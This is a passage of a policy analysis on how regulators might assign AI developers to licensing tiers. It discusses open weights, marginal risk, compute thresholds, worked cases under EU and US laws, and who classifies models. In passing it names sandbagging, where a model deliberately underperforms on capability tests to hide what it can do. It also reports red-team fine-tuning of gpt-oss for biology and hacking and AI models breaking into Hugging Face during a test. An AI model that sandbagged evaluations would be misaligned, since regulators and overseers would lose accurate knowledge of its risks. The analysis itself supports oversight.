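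Open weights also help defenders of computer systems, but people disagree about how much. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

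The economic benefits of open weights are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies examine open-weight models themselves.

These are good reasons to allow most open releases, but they don't make a dangerous model less dangerous. A higher tier would require more testing before release, and the regulator could still approve the release afterward. Some of the benefits are also available with more limited access. For example, vetted researchers can be given the weights to study, and companies can adapt a model through a fine-tuning service. Complete privacy and independence from the provider do require the weights, so a regulator should count losing them as a real drawback of refusing a release.

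### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that governments should look at marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a given risk compared with existing alternatives:

marginal risk = risk after the release − risk without it

Suppose existing open models help 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory exercise, and a new one would help 22%. The new model's marginal risk is 2 percentage points, and banning it would prevent little harm because people can already download models that are almost as capable.

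The weakness of this approach is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A rule that allows any model adding no more than 3 percentage points would let ten releases of 2 points each raise the success rate from 20% to 40%. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. The regulator could prevent this by freezing the baseline, for example at the models available on 1 January 2027. The first release would then be 2 points above the baseline and the second 4, which is over the limit.

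Estimates of the risk an open release adds also depend on the baseline. A closed model may have the same abilities as a new open one, but its filters and account checks stop some people who would misuse it. If a developer compares its open model with what the closed model could do without those protections, the release will seem to add less risk than it does.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, only partly addresses this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's model. But another clause covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and leaves unclear whether help from an open model counts as public. The developer of a second dangerous open model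 could argue that the first had already made the help available. Congress could close this gap by using the "other than a foundation model" limit in both places.

### How far open models lag behind

Several groups have estimated how many months pass before an open model matches the best closed one.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best at the time | About 3 months |
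| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best at the time | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

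The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Judging by release dates, the open model was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's figures instead suggest that open models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. The sources use different tests and dates, so a regulator should not read much into a difference of two or three months.

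All the estimates since 2025 put open models less than a year behind closed ones. If a closed model proves dangerous in January, an open model with similar abilities could plausibly appear between May and August. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a regulator could also use it to decide how to treat the open model. But the lag could grow. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

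Compute thresholds may not catch these models at all. Epoch AI has published estimates of training compute alongside scores on its capabilities index:

| Model | Weights | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with little more than a hundredth of the compute. However, the difference in scores is within the margin of error, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. Both open models are below the EU and US thresholds, so a special rule for open weights would miss them if it applied only above those thresholds.

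### What developers found before releasing weights

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025, citing safety, and released it in August. Before releasing it, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach its High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

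*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the harm an attacker could do with an open model. The researchers assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, and could train an existing model further but couldn't build a similar one from scratch. They made private versions of gpt-oss-120b that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open models.

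In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and its safety advisers concluded that the altered model was also below High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered version.

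Two features of the comparison affect the estimate of marginal risk in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. An attacker would probably get less help from the real service, so this comparison could make publishing gpt-oss look less risky than it was.

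The tests also show that a model can add little risk when the existing risk is high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one biology test. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Thinking Machines did similar tests on its Inkling models in 2026. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. None of this revealed a material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company says that Inkling is not at the frontier and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer.

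Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but the published model was still good at hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

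OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.AI each decided for themselves what test result would be good enough, and each then published its model's weights. A licensing regime could require the same kind of test but have the regulator set the pass mark and an independent laboratory repeat part of it.

### Safeguards that last

A developer might argue that its open model deserves a lower tier because its safeguards are hard to remove. The most promising safeguard of this kind is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that the effect can survive later training. One filtering system used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

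Filtering training data has had mixed results. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for either a narrow topic or a general tendency such as refusing harmful requests. It is especially hard to apply to hacking, because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that a user can give the model the missing information while it is running.

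Some researchers are trying to train models so that altering them would take nearly as much work as retraining them. Others put dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release. Neither approach yet justifies a legal exemption, because the first is not reliable and researchers have shown the second only in small models.

The regulator should test what a model can do after a capable team has tried to get round its safeguards, rather than give credit for a safeguard merely because the developer installed it. If filtering has removed an ability, the model will score low on that test and qualify for the lower tier.

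### How existing rules treat open weights

Governments have not settled on one approach.

| Rule | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Removes some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Can require a new public report |
| US export rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Took the model outside the controls |
| China's draft export controls (October 2026) | Technology that is already public is outside the controls |

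The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act treats much like closed models. Their providers must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from attack. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor, and puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use them.

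Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights can count as a substantial modification. The developer would then have to publish its new report by the time it releases the weights, but would stay in the same tier. The White House's voluntary scheme for testing frontier models for hacking risks did not cover open models in August 2026, according to The Next Web.

Export controls are a poor guide to safety tiers because governments also use them to keep technology from rivals. The US rule of January 2025 restricted the export of weights from the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could already download something better. This based a legal threshold on marginal risk and shared the weakness of that idea, because each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models.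 A 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had likewise advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them at that point.

China's draft has a similar pattern. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers restricted models that a company deploys overseas but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A company that privately copied restricted weights to a foreign data centre would therefore face stricter control than one that sold access from China. Open-source exports would get simplified licences. It is less clear what would happen if a developer wanted to publish restricted technology for the first time, because the full exemption is for technology "already in the public domain".

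The final Chinese rules could be stricter for some models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says officials had earlier discussed options including keeping the most capable future models in China.

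### Combining capability and release

Openness should raise a model's tier only when the extra risk could bring the model to the danger level. In the earlier example of a 100-task test with a danger level of 80%, a closed model had to score below 62% for the lower tier, which allowed 8 points for chance and 10 for hidden abilities. An open model needs a further allowance because people will keep finding ways to improve it after the developer can no longer withdraw it. If that allowance is 10 points, an open model must score below 52%.

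| Score | Developer keeps the weights | Weights for a few vetted holders | Weights for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 52% | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| 52% to 61% | Lower tier | Lower tier, with security rules for holders | Higher tier |
| 62% to 79% | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier; no release before a fuller test |
| 80% or more | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier; no release |

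Openness changes the tier only for models that score between 52% and 61%. Below 52%, a university group would be as free to publish its model as to run it as a service. Above 61%, the model is in the higher tier anyway, and the grade of access affects what the licence allows.

Tse and colleagues use a similar scheme, which would allow full release in a green zone, restricted or staged release in a yellow zone, and no release in a red zone. However, they would also do lighter testing on models that are well behind the best closed models. As with a relative compute threshold, some models that get lighter testing could still be dangerous.

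A model that scores slightly below the best open model might be stronger than it. Suppose the best open model scores 66% and a start-up wants to publish one that scores 64%, with each tested on 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points worse to 11 points better for the start-up's model. The start-up therefore can't rely on these scores to argue that its model adds no risk because people can already download a better one.

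The table puts the new model in the higher tier and requires a fuller test. With 400 tasks, the allowance for chance falls to 4 points. If testers also try thoroughly to bring out everything the model can do, the regulator can drop the 10 points for hidden abilities and keep only the 10 for later improvements. The limit for release would then be 66%, so the model could be released if it scored 64% again. The start-up would lose a few weeks, and the regulator would not have to rely on the other model's existence.

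Marginal risk matters more if both models are above the danger level, say at 84% and 82%. Refusing the second would achieve less than refusing the first would have, because copies of the first will remain available. It could still prevent some harm, since the second model might be cheaper to run, or work with images when the first handles only text. Thinking Machines considered differences of this kind when it assessed Inkling. An old model's knowledge of software flaws also becomes less useful as companies fix them, whereas its knowledge of biology may remain dangerous for decades. The regulator could refuse the release unless the developer shows, against a frozen baseline, that it would add no risk.

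### Who holds the licence once weights have spread

A regulator can normally enforce a licence by threatening to revoke it, but revoking a developer's licence for an open model leaves existing copies working. Requiring everyone who downloads a model to hold a licence would be impossible to enforce when a single model has millions of downloads a month. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who should be responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

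The regulator could divide the duties according to what each party can control. The original developer would need a licence to release a specific version. It would have to complete the tests and documentation before release, then accept reports of problems and publish fixes. A company that substantially modified the model would need its own licence for the new version, much as the European Commission already holds some modifiers responsible as providers. The compute used for the modification should not be the only trigger for this requirement, since a modification that uses little compute can also make a model more dangerous.

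Companies that host the model for paying customers have nearly the same powers as the provider of a closed model. They can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, so they should have the same duties for that model as a closed provider. Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the weights and can remove a dangerous version, although Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered copies. Someone who runs a model privately would need no licence but would still be subject to ordinary criminal law.

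This division would also give a country some control over models from abroad. A British regulator, for example, could require hosting companies in Britain to test a powerful foreign model before offering it to customers. It could not stop the foreign developer from publishing the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware could still download the model and run it privately.

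## Combining the criteria: four cases worked through

Compute thresholds miss distilled models, capability tests can miss a model that underperforms, and user numbers don't exist until after release. A law that uses several criteria to cover these gaps has to state how to combine them, and that rule can affect a company's tier as much as the thresholds do.

### Four ways to combine criteria

Under an "all" rule, an actor enters the tier only if it meets every criterion. To enter the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, for example, a company has to pass the compute, revenue and spending tests. Under an "any one" rule, a single criterion is enough. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier is closer to this, since a model can enter it if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, or if the European Commission decides it belongs there.

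A points score falls between the two. Each criterion adds points, and the tier begins at a set total. Strong evidence on one criterion can then make up for weak evidence on another. But somebody has to choose the weights, and a developer near the threshold can look for the easiest point to lose.

The fourth way is to apply the criteria in order, usually compute first and tests second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute this way, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The European Commission does something similar to decide whether a model is "general-purpose", which is the condition for the AI Act's lowest tier of model duties. It first checks whether the model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It then considers what the model can do. A model that took 10²⁴ operations but only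 transcribes speech passes the filter but still falls outside the tier. An unusually versatile model below 10²³ can also count as general-purpose.

### What each rule gets wrong

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of risky models and flag 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

Under an "any one" rule, a risky model goes unflagged only if both tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Both tests clear a harmless model 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the rule flags the other 19%. An "all" rule flags a model only if both tests do. It catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of risky models and misses 36%, but it flags only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones.

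The table applies these rates to 200 models, 10 of them risky. It also includes a simple points score that places a model in the tier if it fails at least two of three such tests. The last row first uses a low compute threshold, which misses 5% of risky models and lets through 40% of harmless ones, and then applies one of the original tests.

| Rule | Risky models missed | Harmless models flagged | Average number missed, out of 10 | Average number wrongly flagged, out of 190 |
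|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 2 | 19 |
| Any one of two | 4% | 19% | 0.4 | 36 |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 3.6 | 2 |
| Two of three | 10% | 3% | 1 | 5 |
| Low compute threshold, then one test | 24% | 4% | 2.4 | 8 |

Because risky models are rare in this example, most of the models that the "any one" rule flags are harmless. "Any one" is still the better of the two-test rules if missing one risky model is worse than wrongly flagging about 11 harmless ones. That is harder to argue when a flag brings heavier duties.

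A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single test on both errors, but the regulator has to run three tests on every model. If it screened by compute first, it would test about 86 of the 200 models on average, but would miss slightly more risky ones than if it tested them all.

An "all" tier is also easier to avoid than an "any one" tier, because a developer can stay out of it by avoiding just one criterion, whichever is easiest, instead of all of them.

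### Why real tests share mistakes

The 4% figure is too optimistic for most pairs of criteria. A small company that distils a powerful model uses little compute and probably has little revenue and a modest research budget, so criteria based on compute, revenue and spending would all miss it for much the same reason. Similarly, a model that deliberately underperforms in a hacking test may do the same in a biology test.

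Suppose the second test also misses half of the risky models that the first one misses. The "any one" rule then misses 10% instead of 4%, while the "all" rule misses 30% instead of 36%. If the false alarms overlap to the same degree, "any one" flags 15% of harmless models and "all" flags 5%. With complete overlap, both rules would perform like a single test.

It therefore helps to pair criteria that fail for different reasons. Distillation gets a model under a compute threshold, but the model's abilities can still be tested. Sandbagging can hide abilities from a capability test, but it doesn't change the number of operations in the training run. Revenue and spending are a poorer pair, because both are low for a small company.

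Nobody can yet reliably quantify these errors for real criteria, because that would require knowing which models were risky, including those no test flagged.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration, and its thresholds are examples. Compute totals include the training of any weights the developer started from.

- Tier 1, register and take a danger test: any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations, or that scores at least 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
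- Tier 2, get a licence to train and release: any planned run above 10²⁶ operations, until the finished model has taken the danger test. After that, any model that scores at least 62%, or at least 52% if the developer publishes the weights.
- Tier 3, continuous outside assessment of the whole company: any developer that has a Tier 2 model and, with its affiliates, has spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous 36 months.

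The danger test is the earlier 100-task example, which set the danger level at 80% and used lower limits to allow for chance and hidden abilities. Tier 1 applies when any one of its criteria is met, because its duties are light. Tier 2 uses compute before the run and test results afterwards. Tier 3 applies only when all of its criteria are met, because continuous assessment is expensive and only a company with a large budget needs it.

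### The four cases

All four companies are invented.

- Case A is a large lab that sells its models worldwide. It has trained one with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and, over 36 months, has taken in $8 billion and spent $20 billion on AI. The model scores 70% on the danger test.
- Case B is a lab with no revenue and no product. It has spent $2 billion of its investors' money and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which scores 65%.
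- Case C is a small firm that has distilled a model using 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model's general abilities are close to the frontier, it scores 58% on the danger test, and the firm has published the weights.
- Case D is a firm that took an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. It offers the new version as a service in Europe and the United States. The new version scores 50%.

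| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Systemic risk: above 10²⁵ | Large frontier developer: above 10²⁶, with revenue averaging $2.7 billion a year | Very large frontier developer: passes all three tests | Tier 3: a Tier 2 model and $20 billion of spending |
| B | Unclear: above 10²⁵, but the model is not on the market | Frontier developer: above 10²⁶, no revenue | Frontier developer: passes the spending test for "large" but not the revenue test | Tier 2: scores above 62% |
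| C | General-purpose model: above 10²³ but below 10²⁵; the Commission could designate it | Not covered: below 10²⁶ | Not covered: below 10²⁶ | Tier 2: open weights and a score above 52% |
| D | Systemic risk: added 40% to a model already above 10²⁵ | Not covered: total of 7 × 10²⁵ | Not covered: total of 7 × 10²⁵ | Tier 1: above 10²⁵, but scores below 62% |

Case A is easy because every criterion leads to the same tier. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain about five companies.

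In Case B, the lack of revenue keeps the lab in the base tier under both US rules, despite its $2 billion of spending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, required more than $50 million in revenue even for its base tier, so it would have left Case B out entirely. *Congress moves at tech pace* had criticized this gap and welcomed the change in the FRONTIER Act, which imposes duties as soon as a developer crosses the compute threshold. But Case B would still avoid the yearly audit that a company with the same spending and $51 million in revenue would face. The illustrative rule ignores revenue and places the lab by its model's test score.

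In Case C, neither US rule covers the firm, whatever its model can do, because compute is a condition for every tier. The federal regulator could not fix this. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the regulator to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it only allows those thresholds to be raised. Congress would have to pass another law to cover the firm.

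The EU can reach Case C through designation, but only if the Commission notices the model and decides to act. Until then, the firm has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, though it is exempt from some paperwork if its licence qualifies as open source. The illustrative rule covers the model automatically, and outsiders can check the model's index score because the weights are public. Outsiders might not know how capable the model was if the firm had kept it in-house.

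In Case D, the EU and US rules use different thresholds and compare different quantities with them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply their threshold to the total compute, which is below 10²⁶. The European Commission's test is whether the added compute exceeds a third of the original, and 2 × 10²⁵ is more than a third of 5 × 10²⁵. The firm therefore becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), adds that a modifier's duties are limited to the modification, but it is hard to see how the firm could judge whether its changes were dangerous without testing the whole model.

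Across the four cases, the EU imposes duties on more companies than either US rule does. This fits CSIS's conclusion that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The exception is Case B, where the EU's treatment is uncertain.

### Changing one fact

A small change shows which criterion is doing the work in each case.

| Change | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Illustrative rule |
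|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's revenue is $4 billion over 36 months instead of $8 billion | No change | No change | Down to "large" | No change |
| B launches a product in the EU and US and earns $60 million in a year | Clearly systemic risk | No change | Up to "large" | No change |
| C keeps its weights private and sells access | Same tier, but no open-source exemption | No change | No change | Down to Tier 1 |
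| D's starting model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁵ | D is no longer a provider, since it added only 22% | Possibly covered: total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Possibly covered: total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Tier 2 until tested, then Tier 1 |

The change to Case A would free the company from continuous outside assessment under the FRONTIER Act, although its model and research budget would be the same. The lab in Case B would face a new requirement for an equally weak reason. Its first sales would trigger a yearly audit, even though it had been running a powerful model in-house for some time.

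In the changed Case D, the firm starts from a larger model, which probably makes the finished one more capable. The higher compute total may bring the firm under the US rules, though this is uncertain because both define a developer partly by the compute it used itself. In the EU, however, the firm loses its provider duties because its own contribution is now relatively small. The one-third test is a sensible way to divide responsibility between two companies, but a poor measure of how dangerous the finished model is.

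Under the illustrative rule, only Case C changes tier after testing. Its score of 58% is between the limits for open and closed models, so its tier depends on the decision to publish. The rule would be less stable for a model that scored 61% or 62%, because one more correct answer could change whether it needed a licence.

### Signs that a rule sorts badly

A regulator can't observe risk directly, but it can look for patterns that a good rule would be unlikely to produce.

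A cluster of developers or training runs just below a threshold can be one sign of avoidance. The regulator could compare the number of training runs between 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ operations with the number between 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁶. The two bands cover the same ratio, so without avoidance they should contain roughly equal numbers. If 12 runs fell in the lower band and 3 in the upper one, the chance of a split at least that lopsided toward the lower band would be less than 2% without avoidance. The same comparison works for revenue just under $500 million or test scores of 60% and 61%. Clustered test scores might mean that developers are repeating the test until they pass.

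Incidents in the low tiers are another warning that the rule may be placing models too low, though a count of them can mislead. A low tier with 180 models may have more incidents than a top tier with 20 because it is larger. Even equal rates would not prove that the rule had failed, because the top tier's safeguards may have prevented some incidents. The count may also be incomplete, because low-tier developers may have no duty to report incidents. After a serious incident, the regulator should give the model the test for the next tier up. If the model exceeds the danger limit, the rule placed it too low, and the regulator can trace which criterion was responsible.

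The opposite problem is a top tier whose reviews never find anything. Thirty clean reviews in a row would still be consistent with a serious problem in nearly one model in ten. Reviewers may also be missing problems, or developers may be fixing them beforehand because they expect a review. The regulator could check the reviewers by giving them a model with a known fault. If they find the fault but still find nothing in real models, the threshold is probably too low or the criterion is a bad one.

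A tier can also come to cover so many developers that it no longer distinguishes between them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to this.

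SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple that decision is and whether outsiders can verify it. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but only of whether to raise the thresholds. Raising them could help if the top tier were crowded or its reviews kept finding nothing, but it could not address incidents among developers that the law had left out.

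## Who makes the assignment and how it is checked

The four worked cases took each company's compute, spending and test scores as known. In practice, most of these figures come from the company itself, which may save a lot of money by staying in a lower tier. A licensing regime has to settle who uses the figures to assign a tier and how somebody else can check them.

### Three ways to assign a tier

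Under self-classification, the developer works out its own tier and fulfills the duties attached to it. Under designation, the duties begin only when an authority decides that a model or developer belongs in a tier. In a third arrangement, the developer declares its tier by a deadline and the declaration takes effect immediately, but the authority can override it.

| | Self-classification | Designation | Declaration with override |
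|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Weeks or months | Immediate, with later corrections |
| Expertise | The developer knows its model best | The authority has to hire or borrow experts | The authority needs enough experts to check the developer's facts |
| Bias | Towards a lower tier | Towards the authority's own interests | Towards a lower tier wherever nobody checks |
| Legal certainty | Good for a number, poor for a judgement | Poor before the decision, good after it | Fairly good, unless the authority can reopen old cases |

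Self-classification works much better with a criterion such as training compute, which the developer has to estimate anyway, than with a vague one. If a law covered models that "could substantially help" an attacker, each company could choose a reading that excluded its own models. New York's earlier AI rule had this problem, and few companies complied with it.

An authority has less reason than a developer does to prefer the lower tier, though it may want to protect a national champion or use the model itself. It also tends to be slow. For example, the designation of ChatGPT's search feature came after a ten-month wait. An authority can also designate only the models it knows about, which is a serious weakness if a developer keeps its best model in-house.

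Letting developers declare their own tier, with the authority able to override it, is probably the best default because duties start early and the authority can still correct a false claim. But if the authority lacks the staff or data to check declarations, developers are in effect classifying themselves and filing more paperwork to do it.

### The EU procedure

In the EU, providers declare their own models, and the Commission can overrule their claims to an exception. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches high-impact capabilities or after it becomes known that the model will reach them. The notification must include the information that demonstrates this. The provider can also argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in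 the upper tier.

The European Commission can also designate a model itself if it learns that the model has systemic risk and the provider has not notified it. It can do the same for a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a case.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

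The two-week deadline would not work for a licence to train. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer may know only a week before the final pre-training run that it will cross the threshold, so it could notify the Commission as late as a week after training began. This matters little under the AI Act, because the run doesn't have to wait for an answer. A licensing law would have to set the deadline before the run starts, for example 30 days before, and some developers would then have to settle their plans earlier or delay the run.

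### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report). It can also restrict a model's market access and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

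The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. So the office must already have had a working view of who belonged in the upper tier. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed designation and no public list, so outsiders cannot compare that view with their own.

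An override is useful only if the authority hears about a model in time. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高. The Commission has since opened three channels for information: one for complaints from the public, one for reports from whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on other firms' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

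The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 52.

### Self-classification and registration in the United States

California's SB 53 relies on developers to determine for themselves whether they meet the law's compute and revenue tests. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The report predicts that early choices, including which companies the law should cover, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

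New York has opened registration for large frontier developers ahead of the RAISE Act's start on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers. Each developer still has to decide whether it is large enough to register, but officials can compare the list of registered companies with news of big training runs and chip purchases, then ask a missing company to explain why it hasn't registered. Without a register, they can't tell a company that checked and found itself exempt from one that never checked.

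Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company's tier likewise follows from its own compute and accounts. Yearly audits and continuous outside assessment might reveal that a company belonged one tier higher. But they apply only to companies already in the two upper tiers, so a company that wrongly left itself out of the law would undergo neither.

### A secret criterion

The federal government already uses designation for one kind of danger. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

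The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen for early access to other firms' models.

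Keeping a test of hacking ability secret has advantages. A developer can't train its model on tasks it has never seen, or keep the score just below a threshold it doesn't know. The tasks can also include attack methods that the government does not want to reveal. The NSA has unusual expertise in this field. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team top models, which seems overstated, since CAISI also tests them.

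The main drawback is legal uncertainty. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing results only "as appropriate". A developer therefore can't plan a release date around the decision and has little basis for challenging it. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, adds that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally can comment on a federal standard.

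Nobody outside the NSA can correct a bad benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The independent assessment would make the process take longer.

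Hiding the tasks provides most of the benefits of secrecy, so the government could publish nearly everything else, much as exam boards publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret. It could describe the danger level in words, release a few retired tasks as examples and promise an answer within, say, 20 days.

### What has happened under the order

The scheme has become more secretive and apparently less voluntary. About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on leading models. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the administration asked OpenAI later that month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one.

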